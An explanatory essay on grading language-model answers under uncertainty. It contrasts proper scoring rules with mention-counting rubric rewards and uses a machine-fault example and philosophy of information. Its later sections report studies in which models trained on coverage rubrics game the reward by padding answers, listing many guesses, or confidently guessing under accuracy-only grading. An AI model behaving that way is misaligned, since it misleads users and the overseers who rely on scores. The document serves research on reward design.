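# Rewarding calibrated uncertainty instead of lists of possible answers: what proper scoring rules do and mention-counting does not

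## One uncertain question, three ways to answer it

A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often has to answer a question without enough information to settle it. It can give its best guess, name several candidates, or state how likely each candidate is. Developers grade answers to compare models and to train them, so the grading formula strongly influences which kind of answer a model learns to give. Statisticians have long studied scoring rules, which are formulas that score stated probabilities once the true outcome is known. Graders of language models mostly check simply whether the response contains the right answer.

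### The broken machine

Suppose a machine has failed, and exactly one of four parts caused the failure. A model reads the maintenance log and a description of the symptoms, then assigns a probability of 0.60 to the pump, 0.25 to the valve, 0.10 to the sensor and 0.05 to the wiring.

The four causes make up the outcome set, a list of options of which exactly one is true, so their probabilities sum to 1. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, make the same "single fault" assumption in their work on printers, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. The assumption is a fairly mild idealisation. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, argue that two components rarely fail at the same moment, and they group the causes nobody thought of into one "all other" fault.

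Calling the four numbers the model's "beliefs" is shorthand. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so one can calculate how likely it is to write "the pump". That probability is a different quantity from a 60% that the model writes in its answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither the usual training on next-word prediction nor later training on human preferences requires a stated probability to match how often the answer is right. The example assumes the four numbers are the model's real degrees of confidence and leaves aside how the model stores them.

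The model could answer in three ways based on these beliefs. It could make a single guess, "the pump". It could give a disjunctive answer, "the pump, the valve or the sensor", which lists possible causes without their probabilities. Or it could give the distribution, which lists all four causes with their probabilities. The guess has a 60% chance of naming the true cause and the disjunctive answer has a 95% chance, so the disjunctive answer looks like the safer advice.

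It is not obviously the more useful advice. Suppose a repairer has no other information, pays the same price to replace any part, and replaces parts one at a time until the machine runs. If the answer doesn't put the parts in order, the repairer replaces them in random order.

| Answer | Order of repairs | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| "The pump" | Pump, then the other three at random | 1.80 |
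| "The pump, the valve or the sensor" | Those three at random, then the wiring | 2.10 |
| Four probabilities | Pump, valve, sensor, wiring | 1.60 |

The list does worst here because it doesn't show that the pump is the most likely cause. A reader might assume the first item is the most likely, but the wording doesn't guarantee that. Whether the list does worse than the guess depends on the probabilities. If they were 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.02, the guess would lead to 2.30 repairs on average and the list to 2.04. The distribution would still do best, at 1.99.

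Once prices differ, a ranking is no longer enough and the repairer needs the numbers themselves. Heckerman and colleagues show that, with a single fault and independent repair costs, the cheapest plan on average sorts the parts by probability divided by cost. If p₁, p₂, p₃ are the probabilities in the order of repair and C₁, C₂, C₃ the costs, the expected cost is

C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)C₃ + …

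since the repairer pays for each further part only if all the earlier repairs have failed. Let the pump cost $400, the valve $100, the wiring $50 and the sensor $20. The rule puts the sensor first, then the valve, the pump and the wiring, at an expected cost of $372.50. Going from the likeliest cause to the least likely would cost $445.50.

The best plan changes again if the repairer can also make a service call that is certain to fix the machine. If the call costs $300, the best plan is to replace the sensor first and call only if that fails, for an expected cost of $290. The repairer never replaces the pump, even though it is by far the most likely cause. Neither the guess nor the list contains enough information to find this plan.

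The distribution also stays useful after a failed repair. If a new pump does not help, the repairer divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40, and gets 0.625 for the valve, 0.25 for the sensor and 0.125 for the wiring. A repairer who was given only the single guess has three possible causes left and no reason to prefer any of them.

The same kind of uncertainty arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) describes a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The clinician suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone but cannot tell which, and so orders a blood count and a urine test. In another example, a model gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. Probabilities that close are a reason to test before treating, whereas answering only "tuberculosis" would suggest that the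 diagnosis was settled.

### How a grade becomes a habit

The repairer's needs have no direct effect on what a model learns. What counts is the reward, the number that a grader attaches to each answer during reinforcement learning. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the procedure down to a plain loop:

1. Draw some questions from a collection.
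2. Let the model write several answers to each.
3. Have an outside source, such as human raters or a checking program, label the answers good or bad.
4. Adjust the model using those labels.

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the effect similarly: answers with high scores become more likely, and answers with low scores become less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the machine question, five naming the pump and three naming the valve, and the valve turns out to be the cause. The three valve answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.375. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so this step makes "the valve" more likely and "the pump" less likely. Given the evidence in the log, that change is in the wrong direction. But training covers many cases, and if the model's beliefs are accurate,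 the pump is at fault in 60% of the machines that look like this one. Over the whole run, "the pump" earns more reward than "the valve", so the model gradually becomes more likely to give that answer.

So in the long run, the average reward matters far more than the reward in any one case. The choice of algorithm matters less than one might think. Davis and Recht show that when answers are graded simply as right or wrong, several popular methods all increase the probability of a correct answer and differ only in how they rescale it. They also note that the original model must already produce some good answers, or training has nothing to reinforce. Presumably this holds for the form of an answer too. If a model never states probabilities, rewarding it for stating them well has no effect until someone prompts it to state them or shows it examples.

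### Rubrics and judges

A short program can compare a model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. Repair reports and medical advice need a more flexible check, and developers increasingly grade them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. The grader is often a second language model, called an LLM judge.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. For each question, a strong model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers, and a judge scored them. In the simplest version, the judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

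A rubric for the repair report might give a weight of 1.0 to naming the part that failed, 0.7 to explaining how to confirm the fault, and 0.3 to warning the reader to cut the power first. A report that names the right part and includes the warning but does not explain how to confirm the fault scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

Developers vary this method. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. Some rubrics also include faults to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an answer credit for each listed fault it avoids, while *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) deducts points for faults and never lets the total fall below zero.

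The evidence on how far the judge can be trusted is mixed. In *InsightPro* (2026), three human experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.59 with those of the model GPT-6 Astra, so the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for three experts and at most 0.07 for five crowdworkers, so a high agreement figure means little unless we know who the humans were. Even a flawless judge would not remove the problem in the machine example, because it would still apply the criteria and weights the developers chose, and those may favour the wrong kind of answer.

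### Expected score

To find out which answer a formula favours, one calculates its expected score: the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Take the most common formula, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. By the model's own beliefs, "the pump" has an expected score of

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60.

"The valve" has an expected score of 0.25, and "I don't know" has 0. Guessing the pump scores highest, and it would still do so if the model gave the pump a probability of only 0.30 and every other cause less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this incentive central to its explanation of why models state falsehoods so confidently. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer is not penalized, a model should always guess.

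The proposed remedy is to change the scoring formula and tell the model about the change. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering "the pump" then has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so guessing is still worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score falls to 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60, and the model should abstain. The change in formula changes the best answer, even though the model knows no more about the machine than before.

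The choice of formula affects real comparisons between models. Kalai and colleagues note that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, even though o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. An earlier version of their argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists ten popular benchmarks, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong.

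With a rubric, the expected reward is likewise a weighted sum of the chances of meeting each criterion, but with more terms. Suppose the model's report names the pump, explains how to confirm the fault and includes the power warning. The diagnosis has a weight of 1.0 out of 2.0 and a 0.60 chance of being right, so it adds 0.30 to the expected reward. The other two items are certain to meet their criteria, so together they add their full 0.50.

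*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers evidence that models learn to collect such easy points during training. A small model trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum raised its score on case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On physician-written criteria left out of training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and the key decision was often buried in them. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only when a whole group of criteria was met, the model recovered about a third of the loss. This is fairly direct evidence that the weighted sum was partly responsible, at least in medicine. In creative and other writing tasks, LLM judges preferred the trained model. The medical scores also came from an LLM judge, and no clinicians rated the answers.

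None of the formulas so far gives the model a reason to state its four probabilities. Under the one-point formula, its best answer is "the pump". With a penalty for errors, it should either name the pump or abstain, so the repairer learns at most whether the model's confidence is above some threshold.

A better formula is hard to design because the grader never observes the 0.60. The repair shows only that, say, the valve was broken, and a model that gave the valve 0.25 was neither simply right nor simply wrong. The formula has to turn this one outcome and the model's answer into a single score. Averaged over the model's own beliefs about the outcome, that score must be higher for its honest distribution than for a bare guess, a list, or four other numbers that it does not believe. One candidate is a mention-counting reward, which gives credit for each required item found in an answer and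 deducts nothing for other content. Others are the log and Brier scores, which use the stated probabilities.

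## Why "A or B or C" is hard to refute and says little

The list "the pump, the valve or the sensor" is safer than the guess "the pump" because it commits the model to less. The argument runs as follows:

1. A disjunction, such as this list, is false only if every part of it is false.
2. So an added part can raise the probability of the disjunction but never lower it.
3. What a statement tells us is what it rules out.
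4. So an added part can lower what the disjunction tells us but never raise it.

An "or" statement is false only if every part of it is false. A repairer who finds the pump working has refuted "the pump failed", but must also find the valve and the sensor working to refute "the pump, the valve or the sensor failed". Adding an alternative never makes an answer less probable, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and the last term cannot exceed P(B). In the machine example exactly one part failed, so P(A and B) is zero and the probabilities add up, from 0.60 for the pump to 0.85 with the valve, 0.95 with the sensor and 1 with the wiring.

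The argument depends mostly on the claim that a statement informs us by ruling out possibilities. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a theory on this claim in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952). They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The census has 64 possible results, and the content of a statement is the set of results it excludes. "The first person is a young male and the second a young female" excludes 60 of them. "The first is male or young, or the second is female or young, or the third is female or old" excludes one.

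We could also define content as, for example, everything that follows from a statement. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered such definitions too, and required of any definition that if one statement implies another, the information in the first includes the information in the second. "The pump failed" implies "the pump or the valve failed", but the second statement does not imply the first. The conclusion about added parts therefore holds under any definition that meets this requirement.

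Karl Popper made the same connection central to his philosophy of science. He held that scientists should look for theories that tests could show to be false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he argued that a theory's informative content rises as its probability falls, and that its testability rises with its content. "The pump failed because its seal wore out" is less probable than "the pump failed", and a repairer can refute it in one more way, by finding the seal intact. When a model adds possible causes to its list, fewer findings could count against its answer.

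### Two measures of content

Carnap and Bar-Hillel give two measures of a statement's content, both based on its probability P. The first, cont, is 1 − P. The second, inf, is −log₂ P, measured in bits. A statement with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another.

| Answer | P | 1 − P | −log₂ P, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pump" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
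| "The pump or the valve" | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| "The pump, the valve or the sensor" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| All four causes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The three-part answer carries about a tenth of the information in the guess. The four-part answer carries none, because no possible state of the machine could make it false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give "17 × 19 = 323" as an example of a sentence that also has zero semantic information.

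There are two measures because our intuitions about amounts of information conflict. Suppose a model diagnoses a pump fault in each of two unrelated machines, and each diagnosis has a probability of 0.60. The probability that both are right is 0.36, which comes to 1.47 bits. That is exactly twice the figure for one machine, which seems right for two independent reports. On the other measure, 1 − P, each report alone scores 0.40 but the pair scores only 0.64, so the second report adds just 0.24. But 1 − P also fits an intuition that bits do not, because two statements together never score more than the sum of their separate scores, whereas in bits they sometimes do. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that "amount of information" covers at least two concepts. The argument about disjunctions holds on either measure, since both fall whenever P rises.

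Joining claims with "or" quickly reduces the information they carry. If the claims are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, one claim alone carries 1 bit, two joined with "or" carry 0.41 bits, three carry 0.19, five carry 0.046 and ten carry 0.0014. Each added claim roughly halves the information.

### When a list says a lot

How many bits a statement carries depends on what someone already knows. Carnap and Bar-Hillel account for this with a relative measure, which uses the statement's probability given some body of evidence. The table above uses the model's probabilities after it has read the maintenance log. A repairer who has not seen the log might regard the four causes as equally likely. For that repairer, "the pump" carries 2 bits, the three-part list 0.42 bits and the four-part list still 0 bits.

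Now suppose the machine has a hundred parts, all equally likely to be at fault as far as the repairer knows. An answer that names three of them rules out the other 97. It has a probability of 0.03 and carries 5.06 bits, not much less than the 6.64 bits in an answer that names a single part. So a disjunction can be very informative. The number of options it names matters less than the share of the possibilities it excludes, and a list of 97 of the hundred parts would carry only 0.04 bits.

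An answer can be both informative and probably right. In the same example, the repairer gave the three listed parts a combined probability of 0.03 before hearing the answer, but the model has read the log and may well give them 0.95. The best answers are ones the reader would have thought unlikely but that are well supported by evidence the reader lacked. On the four-part machine, the repairer already gave the three-part list a probability of 0.75, so hearing it changes little.

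A list also gives the reader hints that none of these measures count. "The pump or the valve" suggests that the model gives both causes substantial and similar probabilities, whereas "the pump" does not mention the valve. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately leave out what a speaker intends to convey and what a hearer infers. The hint can be useful, but the repairer has to guess the probabilities, because the same words would fit 0.84 and 0.01 or 0.43 and 0.42.

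### Improbability is not a virtue in itself

An obvious objection is that anyone who followed only this reasoning would make wild guesses. "The wiring" carries 4.32 bits by the model's probabilities, almost six times as much as "the pump", but it is wrong 19 times in 20. A contradiction has probability 0, so it carries infinitely many bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result and remark that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". Their measures describe how much a sentence asserts, not whether it is true.

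According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wanted statements that have high content and also come close to the truth, so he did not value improbability for its own sake either. He tried to define this closeness, which he called verisimilitude, by comparing the true and false consequences of rival theories. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that his definitions fail in the cases that matter most. If a false theory has more content than its rival, it has more false consequences as well as more true ones, so it cannot count as closer to the truth under his definitions. Popper conceded the point. His failure suggests that truth and content are hard to combine.

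A simple repair to the measure, in which an answer earns its bits only if it is true, would lead the model to leave out the part it most suspects. Under the model's probabilities, "the pump" has an expected value of 0.60 × 0.74 = 0.44 bits, "the valve" has 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, and "the valve or the sensor" has 0.53, the highest of any answer. This happens because the rule uses the same probability to measure both how likely an answer is to be true and how informative it is.

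The philosopher Isaac Levi treated choosing what to believe like making a bet. A bolder conclusion gives more information if it is true, but is more likely to be wrong. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces Levi's stable programme back to his first book, *Gambling with Truth*. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies truth and information as the two basic values in Levi's account.

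In a simple version of Levi's rule, the value of an answer is

P − q × (share of the outcome set that the answer leaves open).

The number q lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much risk of error the inquirer will accept for the sake of information. "The pump" leaves open one cause in four, so its share is 0.25, whatever its probability. That separates the two jobs. The machine example gives these values:

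| Answer | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pump" | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| "The pump or the valve" | 0.80 | 0.70 | **0.55** |
| "The pump, the valve or the sensor" | 0.875 | **0.725** | 0.50 |
| All four causes | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The cautious inquirer says nothing, the moderate one gives the three-part list, and the bold one names two parts. At q = 0, where only avoiding error counts, the empty answer is always best. But for a suitable q, a list is the right conclusion under Levi's rule.

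But the repairer who sees three names cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the model was cautious. The right q also depends on how much a mistake would harm the reader, and the model often lacks that information. And the rule selects a conclusion to accept, so the answer leaves out the probabilities behind it.

An answer with more content isn't always more helpful, either. In the earlier variant with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.02, the three-part list helped the repairer more than the guess did, although the list carries only 0.03 bits and the guess carries 1.51. The guess is wrong 65% of the time, and then it misleads the repairer.

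### How people weigh accuracy against precision

Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied this trade-off in human judgment, mostly with numerical ranges. A range is shorthand for a disjunction. "140 to 150 countries" means 140 or 141 or 142, and so on, so widening the range adds possible answers.

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster asked participants in three studies to rank estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", learned that the correct number was 159, and said which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster (1997) recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that 90% preferred "140 to 150", although only "50 to 300" contains the correct number.

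Yaniv and Foster explain such choices with a model that weighs the width of a range against its normalized error, (t − m)/g, where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width. The midpoint of the narrow estimate is off by 14 countries, or 1.4 times the width of the range. The wide estimate has a normalized error of only −0.06, but its range is too wide to be of much use. In an earlier test, reported in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to imagine that they were a senator with two aides. One aide estimates federal spending on education at $20 to 40 billion, the other at $18 to 20 billion, and the true figure turns out to be $22.5 billion. The participants chose which aide they would rather consult in future. Across many such pairs, the model predicted their preferences.

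The 1997 experiments tested people who make estimates. Three groups of 43 or 44 people each answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group picked a range from a set of coarser and finer scales, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges contained the right answer 55% of the time. The second group gave ranges that they were 95% confident contained the answer, and 43% of those ranges did. The third group gave a best guess and a margin of error, and their ranges contained the answer 45% of the time.

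The second group's result is the most informative because its members had explicit instructions to be right 95% of the time. To reach that rate, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. For example, a guess of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States becomes 80 to 380 million when widened fivefold, which was enough only for the best-calibrated participant, and at 17 times the width its lower end falls below zero.

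Psychologists usually call this overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster suggest instead that people give up some accuracy to be informative, because listeners expect it. The widths do carry information, since people in all three groups gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. The first group used the coarsest scale, which was certain to contain the answer, for only 16% of its estimates.

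The two explanations are hard to separate with these data, because a person who misjudges the size of their own errors can give the same narrow range as a person who knowingly trades accuracy for precision. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the others'. Participants may have put being informative ahead of following the instructions, or they may not have known how wide a 95% range needed to be.

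Other experiments lend the trade-off some support. Yaniv and Foster describe work by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), who asked people whether someone fitting a description belonged to a narrow category, such as the physics department, or a broader one that contains it, such as the natural sciences. People often chose the narrow category, even in a study where the broad one offered a higher expected payoff. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) gave people full control over how precise to be and found that those who knew little about a question often gave an answer too precise for their own standard of confidence. People could escape this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

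Philosophers have applied the idea to explicit "A or B" answers. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern uses the example of guessing who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump" is more informative, while "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be accurate, so a person's guess depends on how they weigh informativeness against accuracy. The essay argues that this is a reason to doubt that overly precise guesses always reveal overconfidence.

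These findings apply only partly to the machine example. A wrong number can still be close, and 150 is a good substitute for 159 for most purposes, but if the valve failed, "the pump" isn't nearly right. Tolerating a precise error may therefore make more sense for quantities than for separate causes. People's preferences also aren't a standard of accuracy, since the 90% who chose "140 to 150" chose a false answer. The experiments do show that ordinary readers value precision, which a simple check for truth doesn't measure.

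### Three kinds of hedging

People use "hedging" for at least three ways of expressing uncertainty, and the argument about disjunctions applies fully to only one.

"The pump, the valve or the sensor failed" is a disjunction. It has a definite meaning, and it would be false if only the wiring had failed. A broad phrase such as "a mechanical fault" can stand for a list like this. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) treats people's guesses as compressed versions of a probability distribution. The list can be seen the same way. The model had a probability for each of four causes, and the list keeps only the division between the three likely causes and the unlikely one.

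The claim "The failure may be linked to the pump" is vague because it is unclear what the repairer would have to find to show that it was wrong. If the valve turns out to be broken, someone can still defend the claim by replying that "may" only expressed a possibility and that "linked to" never meant "caused by". The word "may" fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%. Nobody can calculate the claim's content in bits without first deciding what it excludes, and on the most generous reading it excludes none of the four causes. This makes it even harder to refute than the three-part list, which broken wiring would refute.

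"There is a 60% chance that the pump failed" states a probability. It expresses doubt as openly as the other two, but exactly. Many people find this exactness uncomfortable. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. If someone estimates this off the top of their head, "12%" may seem too precise, and "pretty unlikely" feels easier to defend. Lewis objects that ordinary language has few expressions for degrees of uncertainty. He prefers to keep the precise number and say separately how resilient it is, meaning how much further information would be likely to change it.

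There is good evidence that the precision is worth keeping. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues examined 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the numerical probabilities to match common verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. The finding concerns people who practised forecasting with numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that a language model's 60% differs meaningfully from its 65%.

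Stated probabilities pose a problem for this section's argument, because a distribution that gives every cause some chance rules out none of them. "60% pump, 25% valve, 10% sensor, 5% wiring" is consistent with the repairer finding a broken valve, and whether a single outcome can ever refute a probability is a separate question. Judged by what it rules out, the distribution is no more informative than a list of all four causes, yet the distribution let the repairer find the cheapest plan. Its information is in how it divides the probability among the causes, so a grader has to check how much probability the answer gave to the part that actually failed.

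## How counting mentions rewards listing everything

The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and s₁, s₂ and so on are 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, the reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this quantity rubric recall in *Eat Your Precision*. Recall is the share of required items that an answer contains. It is usually paired with precision, the share of the answer's content that is correct and needed, but the formula has no term for precision.

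### What a list earns

Suppose a judge applies the criterion "names the part that failed" and accepts any answer that includes the right name. The model must answer before anyone knows which part failed. If it names a set of parts A, it meets the criterion exactly when the failed part is in A. Only one part failed, so the expected score is the sum of the probabilities of the parts in A.

Adding a cause to the list therefore never lowers the expected score, which rises from 0.60 for the pump alone to 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00 as the other three are added. If the diagnosis is worth half the rubric and the model is certain to earn the other half, the expected rewards are 0.80, 0.925, 0.975 and 1.00. The answer with the highest expected score lists all four causes, which gives zero bits of information about which one is correct.

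Listing all four parts earns full marks whatever the model believes. A model that never opened the maintenance log could do it, so this criterion gives the model no reason to read the log. Only a model that is certain the answer is the pump can expect to score as well by naming one part, and even then listing all four would not lower its score.

Training on mention-counting pushes the model only towards lists. Suppose the model writes eight answers, five saying "the pump" and three naming all four parts. If the pump failed, all eight score 1, so no answer beats the group average and GRPO changes nothing. If any other part failed, the three lists score 1 and the five guesses score 0, so the lists become more likely. When single guesses compete with one another, bad luck in one case evens out over many machines, but it can't here because no outcome scores a guess above a list.

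Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, give a general formula for scoring classifiers that return a set of candidates. A set of s candidates scores g(s) if it contains the truth and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is g(s) times the set's total probability. Recall is the case where g(s) is 1 for every size. They consider it of little use for judging such sets because it doesn't penalize larger ones.

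All this assumes that the judge accepts a list. If the criterion were "identifies the valve as the cause", a strict judge would reject "the pump, the valve or the sensor". The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is looser. Under it, the judge marks an answer correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right one, and a list arguably covers it.

Judges also misapply strict criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI classified 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training gave credit that three stronger models all refused. In 36% of these cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted a related concept or a similar topic as a match. A judge that makes these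 errors could easily accept "the pump, the valve or the sensor" as a diagnosis of the valve.

### What training on coverage does to long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. In the most relevant run, the training judge was a fairly strong model that agreed with the reference judges on 92% of criteria. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

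The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to correctness and things it should avoid. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. They call this evidence correlational, and their computing budget allowed only one training run per set-up.

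Ryu and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the same base model and a different training judge. The standard coverage reward raised recall from 22.6 to 35.7 and cut precision from 46.6 to 25.5. They counted a sentence towards precision only if it was factually correct and needed to meet the rubric, so about three quarters of the trained model's sentences were incorrect, unnecessary or both. The average answer length rose from 2,432 to 9,195, presumably in characters, since the limit was 2,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, chose the trained model's answer over the original's only 3.1% of the time. The harm was smaller in science, where recall rose from 27.3 to 31.4, precision fell from 41.8 to 33.5, and the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons.

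I would trust the direction of these results more than the size of the win rates.

The judge's instructions make a large difference. One variant that Ryu and colleagues trained won 20.7% of comparisons under one prompt and 88.6% under another. They did not report the standard reward under the second prompt. The first prompt came from Mahmoud and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent checks on this point.

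*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a simpler test that needs no training. It edits an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scores them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing raised it by about 1. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. In science, where a criterion may require a derivation, 195 of 300 such naming edits left the reward unchanged. So the problem depends on how people write the criteria, and medical rubrics seem especially easy to satisfy with names.

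### Do models learn to answer "A or B or C"?

The medical studies measure how much unneeded material long answers include, such as a paragraph on hydration in a reply about a feverish baby. That is different from listing alternative answers to a question with only one right answer. *TaxoBench* (2026) doesn't test that kind of list either, because it asked research agents to find the papers that experts cite on a topic, and those questions had many right answers. Three recent agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

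The closest to a direct test is an experiment in *A²Search* (2025), which trains models on questions that may have several valid answers. More than half of the training questions had only one. The reward penalized imperfect F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and *A²Search* varied the strength of that penalty. With almost no pressure for precision, the model quickly learned to list many answers so that at least one would match. With a strong penalty it settled on about one answer, and with an intermediate penalty it gave a moderate number. The expected-score calculation predicts this pattern. Because the training mixed both types of question, the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if every question had a single answer.

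Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, looked for the habit in finished systems. Some of their 900 research questions have a single answer, and they count "Canberra or Sydney" as a failed answer to a question about Australia's capital. Across ten systems, between 1.9% and 11.7% of responses contained everything required plus something wrong. The weakest system had the lowest rate, but mostly because it seldom found the right answer. Among responses that contained every right item, about 10% to 21% also included wrong ones, depending on the system. These figures pool single-answer questions with requests for lists, where the extra item may be an honest mistake, such as including Pluto among the planets. They also don't show how training produced the behaviour.

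A longer answer isn't necessarily hedged, either. *SanSi* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose answers grew during training from 2.6 words to 3.6 or 5.5, depending on the reward. The grader classed at most 0.7% of them as hedged. The model had learned to write "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference answer was "Dr. Socrates", because the reward often treated the two as the same option and there was no penalty for the extra words.

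There is good evidence that coverage rewards make long answers worse, and some evidence that models learn to list guesses when precision hardly matters. None of this work includes a clean experiment in which each question has one right answer and the model is rewarded for mentioning it.

### Caps and prices

The obvious fix is to limit how many options an answer may name. The model then does best by naming the most probable options until it reaches the cap. With a cap of two, its best answer is "the pump or the valve". *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) already does something similar. Its grader reads only the first m answers, and repeated answers earn nothing during training. Puri and colleagues note that when only one answer is valid, a coverage reward over K candidates amounts to giving credit if any of them is right.

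Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, point out that a cap doesn't adapt to how ambiguous the case is. Under a cap of two, a model that is 99% sure of the pump still loses nothing by adding the valve, while a model that considers five parts about equally likely can name only two. They also observe that choosing the top options requires only a ranking. The model would give the same answer whether its top two probabilities were 0.60 and 0.25 or 0.30 and 0.29, so it has no incentive to distinguish between these cases.

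Limiting the length of an answer instead of the number of names it lists doesn't help much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, making the medical model's answers 42% shorter raised its score on the held-out physician criteria by only about one point.

Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for every option named adapts better. The expected score is then the sum of (pᵢ − λ) over the options in the answer, so the model should name an option only if its probability exceeds λ. (At exactly λ, naming it makes no difference.) Chzhen and colleagues trace this approach to work by Ha in 1996 and 1997. In the machine example, the best answer at a penalty of 0.20 is "the pump or the valve", with an expected score of 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. At 0.08 the model should also name the sensor, at 0.30 it should name only the pump, and at 0.70 it should name nothing.

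Levi's rule for accepting conclusions has the same form. It subtracts q times the share of causes left open, which with four causes means subtracting q/4 for each cause named. It also has the same drawback that someone must choose the size of the penalty, which Chzhen and colleagues remark is hard to do in advance.

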